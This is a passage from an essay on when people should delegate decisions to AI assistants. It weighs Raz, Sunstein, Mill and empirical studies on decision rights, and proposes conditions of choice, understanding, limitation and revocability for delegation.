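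Kirby explains that, for Raz, consent can make an authority legitimate only in marginal cases, where the authority almost meets the other conditions. A system that the clinic imposed without asking anyone could therefore have legitimate authority over its patients if it served them well enough. Anyone who thinks the clinic wronged its patients has to explain why it should have asked them.

### Matters more important to decide than to get right

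Part of the explanation is Raz's own independence condition, under which an authority is legitimate only in matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. Placani gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about the toys loses nothing by leaving the question to the board, but the condition might not hold for a member who regards the decision as an important exercise of her autonomy.

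A simple formula, which is not Raz's own, shows what the condition implies for AI. Let *p* be the chance that a person decides correctly, *q* the chance that the machine does, *V* the value of a correct decision over a wrong one, and *A* the value to her of deciding for herself. Handing the decision over is better if

(*q* − *p*) × *V* > *A*

Since *q* can't exceed 1, the left side can't exceed (1 − *p*) × *V*. If *A* is greater than that, she should keep the decision however good AI becomes. For an appointment, *A* may be close to zero, so even a slightly better machine is worth using. For other decisions, *A* may outweigh the advantage of today's machine but not that of a better one, so she would have reason to reconsider as AI improves.

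The formula works only if *A* and *V* can be measured on one scale. Placani doubts that they always can be, and argues that a person who can't compare them can't know whether the authority over her is legitimate. Few people could say how many months of life they would give up to choose their own treatment. But if the patient can't make that comparison, neither the clinic nor the software has a better way to make it for her, which is a reason to leave the question to her.

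Raz's view of autonomy suggests which matters people should decide themselves. He holds that people partly create what is valuable in their own lives by choosing projects, commitments and relationships, so the correct answer to such a choice does not fully exist until somebody makes it. An AI system might accurately predict that two people would be happy together, but if it assigned them to each other, they would not have chosen each other, and most people want that choice to be part of a marriage. Couples in arranged marriages may reply that they committed themselves afterwards. That may be true, but they still had to make the commitment themselves. Choosing a vocation, joining a religion and deciding whether to have children are similar. The normal justification thesis gives less support for following the machine in these cases, because the person doesn't yet have all the reasons that the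 machine is supposed to help her follow.

People also owe it to others to make some decisions themselves. A juror who votes as a program recommends has not given the defendant the judgment he was entitled to, even if the verdict is correct.

High stakes alone do not give a person reason to make a decision herself. A patient has no reason to want to choose where the surgeon cuts, even though her survival may depend on it. She has much more reason to decide whether to have the operation, because that choice depends on what she wants to do with her life.

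### Sunstein on the right not to choose

Raz's limit covers first-order decisions that people should make themselves. It doesn't explain why it is wrong to impose a machine on people for decisions they could sensibly delegate. Sunstein (2024) offers a reason in *Second-Order Agency*. He observes that many people want to make their own choices and also want second-order agency, the power to decide when to make them. The clinic that automated its appointments without asking patients took this power from them, even if their appointments improved.

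The same idea counts against defending human choice by requiring it. In *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014), Sunstein argues that an institution is paternalistic if it makes people choose when they would rather not. Suppose the clinic, worried about its patients' autonomy, made each of them pick from thirty slots every month. It would override the wishes of patients who wanted to leave the matter to somebody else, just as assigning every slot would override the wishes of patients who wanted to choose. If patients could opt out, the clinic would be encouraging them to choose without forcing them.

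This is a strong defence of delegation, but a company could abuse it by claiming that everyone who left a setting unchanged had chosen not to choose, even people who never saw the setting. So the clinic would need to ask each patient at least once and accept her answer.

AI could reduce the burden of deciding and the harm from mistakes so much that almost every decision would be worth handing over if nothing else mattered. But in an earlier draft of the same article, Sunstein also recognises the value of learning and of developing one's own preferences, which can be a reason to choose for oneself. A machine that made perfect decisions and spared people all the effort of deciding would not reduce that value.

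### Algorithms as thought partners

AI might instead help people decide well for themselves. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, propose algorithms that bring people closer to their own most considered judgment. They borrow the term "reflective equilibrium" from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it of moral judgments. They mean the choice a person would make if she had carefully thought through all the information she could feasibly have at the time. They define her error as

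error = the choice she makes − the choice she would make on reflection

They argue that most existing approaches assume too much about this error. Leaving people alone assumes that it is close to zero. Nudging, such as enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they object, assumes that nearly everyone errs in the same direction. But an employee about to be evicted may need to save less. A system that recommends what similar people chose assumes that their errors cancel out, and if they don't, it will recommend popular mistakes.

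Their model is an American savings programme called Save More Tomorrow. A financial consultant offered to discuss retirement with 315 employees, and 286 were interested. Of those who met him, 28 per cent raised their savings at once, 56 per cent committed to an increase at their next pay rise, and 16 per cent decided against any increase. A single default would have treated them all alike. But the consultant was human, and there is less evidence that AI could do the same. Ludwig and colleagues show a language model turning a confusing court summons and two credit card offers into plain English, but they don't test whether people then choose better.

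The proposal protects a person's values better than her role in deciding. Ludwig and colleagues care about the choice a person ends up with, and say in a footnote that she need not do the reflecting herself. An algorithm that correctly predicted her choice and made it for her could meet their goal without involving her. They treat the amount of reflection as a design question, to be settled by weighing the effort saved against the benefits of agency.

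They also give a practical reason to keep people involved. An employee who doesn't know that her employer has enrolled her in a pension plan will have less money at the end of each month, and may borrow to make up the difference. So whether saving more was right for her depends partly on whether she knew about it. The patient's appointments similarly affect the rest of her life. If her assistant moves a consultation to a Friday without her noticing, she may agree to work that day.

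It is also hard to tell whether an algorithm has found someone's considered judgment. Ludwig and colleagues suggest giving a random sample of users more information and different framings of the same choice. If their decisions stay the same, that is some evidence that their views were settled. The researchers call the test imperfect, and people who are merely stubborn would probably pass it too. A patient who had learned to dismiss any suggestion that didn't come from her assistant would also pass.

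### Mill on exercising judgment

John Stuart Mill gave a reason to choose for oneself that doesn't depend on choosing correctly. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that perception, judgment and even moral preference are "exercised only in making a choice", and that they improve with use, as muscles do. Someone who lets the world choose his plan of life, he wrote, needs only an ape's ability to imitate. Mill granted that such a person might be guided well and kept from harm, but asked what he would be worth as a human being. He imagined machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles, try legal cases and say prayers, and thought that exchanging people for them would be a considerable loss.

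Mill makes a psychological claim that judgment weakens without use, which is plausible, though the evidence on deskilling is mixed. He also makes a claim about value, that a person with developed faculties has a better life even if somebody else could have managed her affairs more successfully, and this would still apply if a perfect adviser were invented.

Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* applies similar reasoning to AI. People learn to deliberate by doing it and seeing what follows, so a system that decides and acts for them interrupts the practice that autonomy requires. A system that offers ready-made answers to choose from is less troubling, but still leaves them less to work out. The essay also quotes the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's view that civilisation advances as people become able to perform more operations without thinking about them,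 and notes that pilots who use an autopilot still know how to fly.

Whitehead's remark limits Mill's argument. Choosing an appointment slot from a list takes very little judgment, so a patient who delegates it loses little practice. The argument counts against delegating most of life's demanding choices, or delegating them before learning to make them. Even then, practice is only one consideration among several, and saving a patient's kidney matters more than giving the patient practice in making medical decisions.

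AI need not always take away people's practice at making decisions. Ludwig and colleagues describe a training programme for Chicago police that included a simulator in which officers judged ambiguous situations and then learned what they had got wrong. In a randomised trial with 2,070 officers, the programme reduced their use of non-lethal force by 23 per cent. The result doesn't separate the simulator's effect from that of the rest of the training, but it suggests that software can give people more practice at deciding than their work alone would.

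### Conditions for delegating a decision

Mill also considered someone who freely sells himself into slavery, and thought the law should refuse to enforce the contract. He held that others should normally respect a person's voluntary choices out of regard for his liberty, and because choosing something is evidence that he wants it or can at least bear it. But a man who sells himself gives up all future use of his liberty in a single act, so regard for his liberty is no reason to hold him to the contract. Mill concluded that freedom can't require that a person be "free not to be free".

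Mill's reasoning about slavery also applies to much milder arrangements, such as letting an assistant run one's diary. It explains when a person's agreement gives others a good reason to accept her delegation, and four conditions follow from it.

Respect for a person's liberty is a reason not to interfere when a machine makes her decisions, but only if she, rather than the clinic, chose to hand them over.

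A patient must also understand what she is handing over. Mill held that an official could seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man didn't want to fall into the river. Similarly, if a patient thinks her assistant only books appointments, she hasn't agreed to let it decline treatment.

The delegation must be revocable in practice, which follows most directly from the slavery case.

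Even delegation that can be cancelled at any time must be limited. Someone who handed over every decision would also hand over the decision whether to cancel. To keep her freedom, she has to keep at least that decision, along with enough others to stay capable of making it.

These conditions need some flexibility. A gambler may ask his bank to block all payments to betting firms for a year, with no way for him to revoke the block if he changes his mind. This binds him, but only in one activity and for a limited time. Making a delegation binding does less harm the narrower and shorter it is. Mill accepted that ordinary life constantly requires people to agree to particular limits on their freedom.

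The conditions also don't imply that anyone should stop a person from letting AI run her life. Mill wanted the law to treat the slave contract as void. He would likewise tolerate Mormon polygamy among consenting people as long as anyone dissatisfied could leave. By the same reasoning, the law could let people delegate as much as they like but refuse to enforce any term that stopped them from taking the decisions back. This would be compatible with Sunstein's objection to forcing people to choose.

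### An appointment and a treatment

Suppose the patient is deciding what to hand over to an assistant. She could let it book her appointments for a year. She could also let it choose between two treatments, one of which would probably lengthen her life but leave her unable to have children.

| Condition | Booking appointments | Choosing the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | She turns the assistant on | She asks it to choose |
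| Understood | She knows which calendar it uses and what it puts first | She would have to know how it weighs extra years against having children |
| Limited | It covers one task for one year | It is a single decision, but it affects much of the rest of her life |
| Revocable | She can cancel a booking or the whole arrangement | She can change her mind only until the treatment takes effect |

The appointments pass easily. The assistant may sometimes choose badly, but she can see the result and correct it.

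The treatment passes the test of choice and could pass the test of understanding, but she may not have decided how much she wants children, which would leave the assistant with no settled preference to follow. It would have to infer one from people like her or from her past behaviour, and would then be deciding for her how much she wants children. Revocability is the greater difficulty, because dismissing the assistant the day after the treatment would not restore her ability to have children. When an act is irreversible, being able to revoke the delegation protects her only if she can do so before the act, so the clinic would have to ask for her agreement immediately before treatment.

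She could still delegate much of the work. The assistant might estimate her chances under each treatment far better than she could, explain the side effects and ask what she would regret. She could then decide how much the extra years are worth to her. Some patients will be exhausted and want to accept whatever the assistant recommends, just as patients have long asked doctors what they would do. Forcing them to deliberate would be cruel. But a patient can ask a doctor for his reasons and judge whether she shares them, and she needs to be able to do the same with the assistant.

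### Evidence on what people want to decide

Whether people value deciding for its own sake is partly an empirical question, but it is hard to test because someone who keeps a decision may simply expect to choose better. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), the economists Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz separated the two motives. Participants could keep control of a project or delegate it to a partner, and the project was more likely to succeed if whoever controlled it put in more effort. Participants stated the minimum effort they would require from the partner to give up control. At that level of effort, by their own account, keeping control and delegating were equally good.

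The researchers later showed participants the same chances and payoffs as two lotteries, one matching keeping control and the other matching delegation, with no project to control. They asked how much money each lottery was worth to them. Someone who cared only about results would have valued the two equally. Most participants valued the delegation lottery more, on average by about 17 per cent. They had therefore required better prospects before they would give up control, which suggests that they valued control itself.

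The experiment is good evidence that many people care about more than results. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the delegate was another person with his own interests. Some participants may have disliked depending on another person's choice, and they might mind depending on a machine less, or more. The sums were also small, and controlling a laboratory project is very different from running one's own life.

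In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person rated one task from each area. Participants said how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

The average was highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51). Physical health, creative work and professional tasks were all just below 2. People wanted AI to do the entire task in 15 per cent of cases and none of it in 16 per cent. For mental health and emotional support, the share who wanted none was 31.8 per cent.

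These answers fit Raz's limit only roughly. People kept more of the emotional and creative tasks for themselves, which would fit a wish to decide personal matters themselves. But once Wheeler and colleagues controlled for other factors, people were no less willing to automate tasks that affected their long-term well-being or identity. Trust in the AI mattered most. Each extra point of trust, on a five-point scale, went with 0.47 points more automation, while each extra point of worry that life would become less fulfilling went with only 0.08 points less. Most of the reluctance may therefore be doubt that the AI would do the task well, which a better system could remove.

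Wheeler and colleagues also report that people often preferred "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and a human keeps the final say. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". However, only 8.8 per cent of the written answers explicitly asked for review, approval or similar control. Another 66.2 per cent asked the AI to help or advise. The people who wrote those answers may have meant that a human would decide, but they didn't say so. Of the answers about scheduling appointments, 76.8 per cent asked the AI to carry out the task. The question went only to people who wanted at least some automation.

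The tasks were hypothetical, and the participants knew AI unusually well, with about 88 per cent calling themselves at least moderately knowledgeable. People who had made fewer or more mistakes with it might disagree with them about when to hand decisions over.

### From preferences to permission

Preferences matter morally because they affect what people lose. If someone values choosing her own treatment, taking the choice from her harms her even if the result is better, and *A* in the formula is higher for her than for someone who doesn't care. The experiment by Bartling, Fehr and Herz is therefore evidence against justifying automation by its results alone. The survey can also help designers decide where to ask for approval and where people would find being asked a nuisance.

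But preferences can't show who is entitled to decide. A manager may enjoy controlling his staff's working hours, but that gives the staff no reason to let him. Past delegation may also have changed what people prefer. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had used AI for a task wanted more of that task automated. They may have learned that it worked well, liked automation from the start, or lost interest in doing the task themselves. The survey can't distinguish these explanations.

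Averages also hide disagreement. Travel had the highest average preference for automation, yet in about one in ten cases, people wanted AI to do none of the task. A railway that followed the average and sold tickets only through AI assistants would overrule those people.
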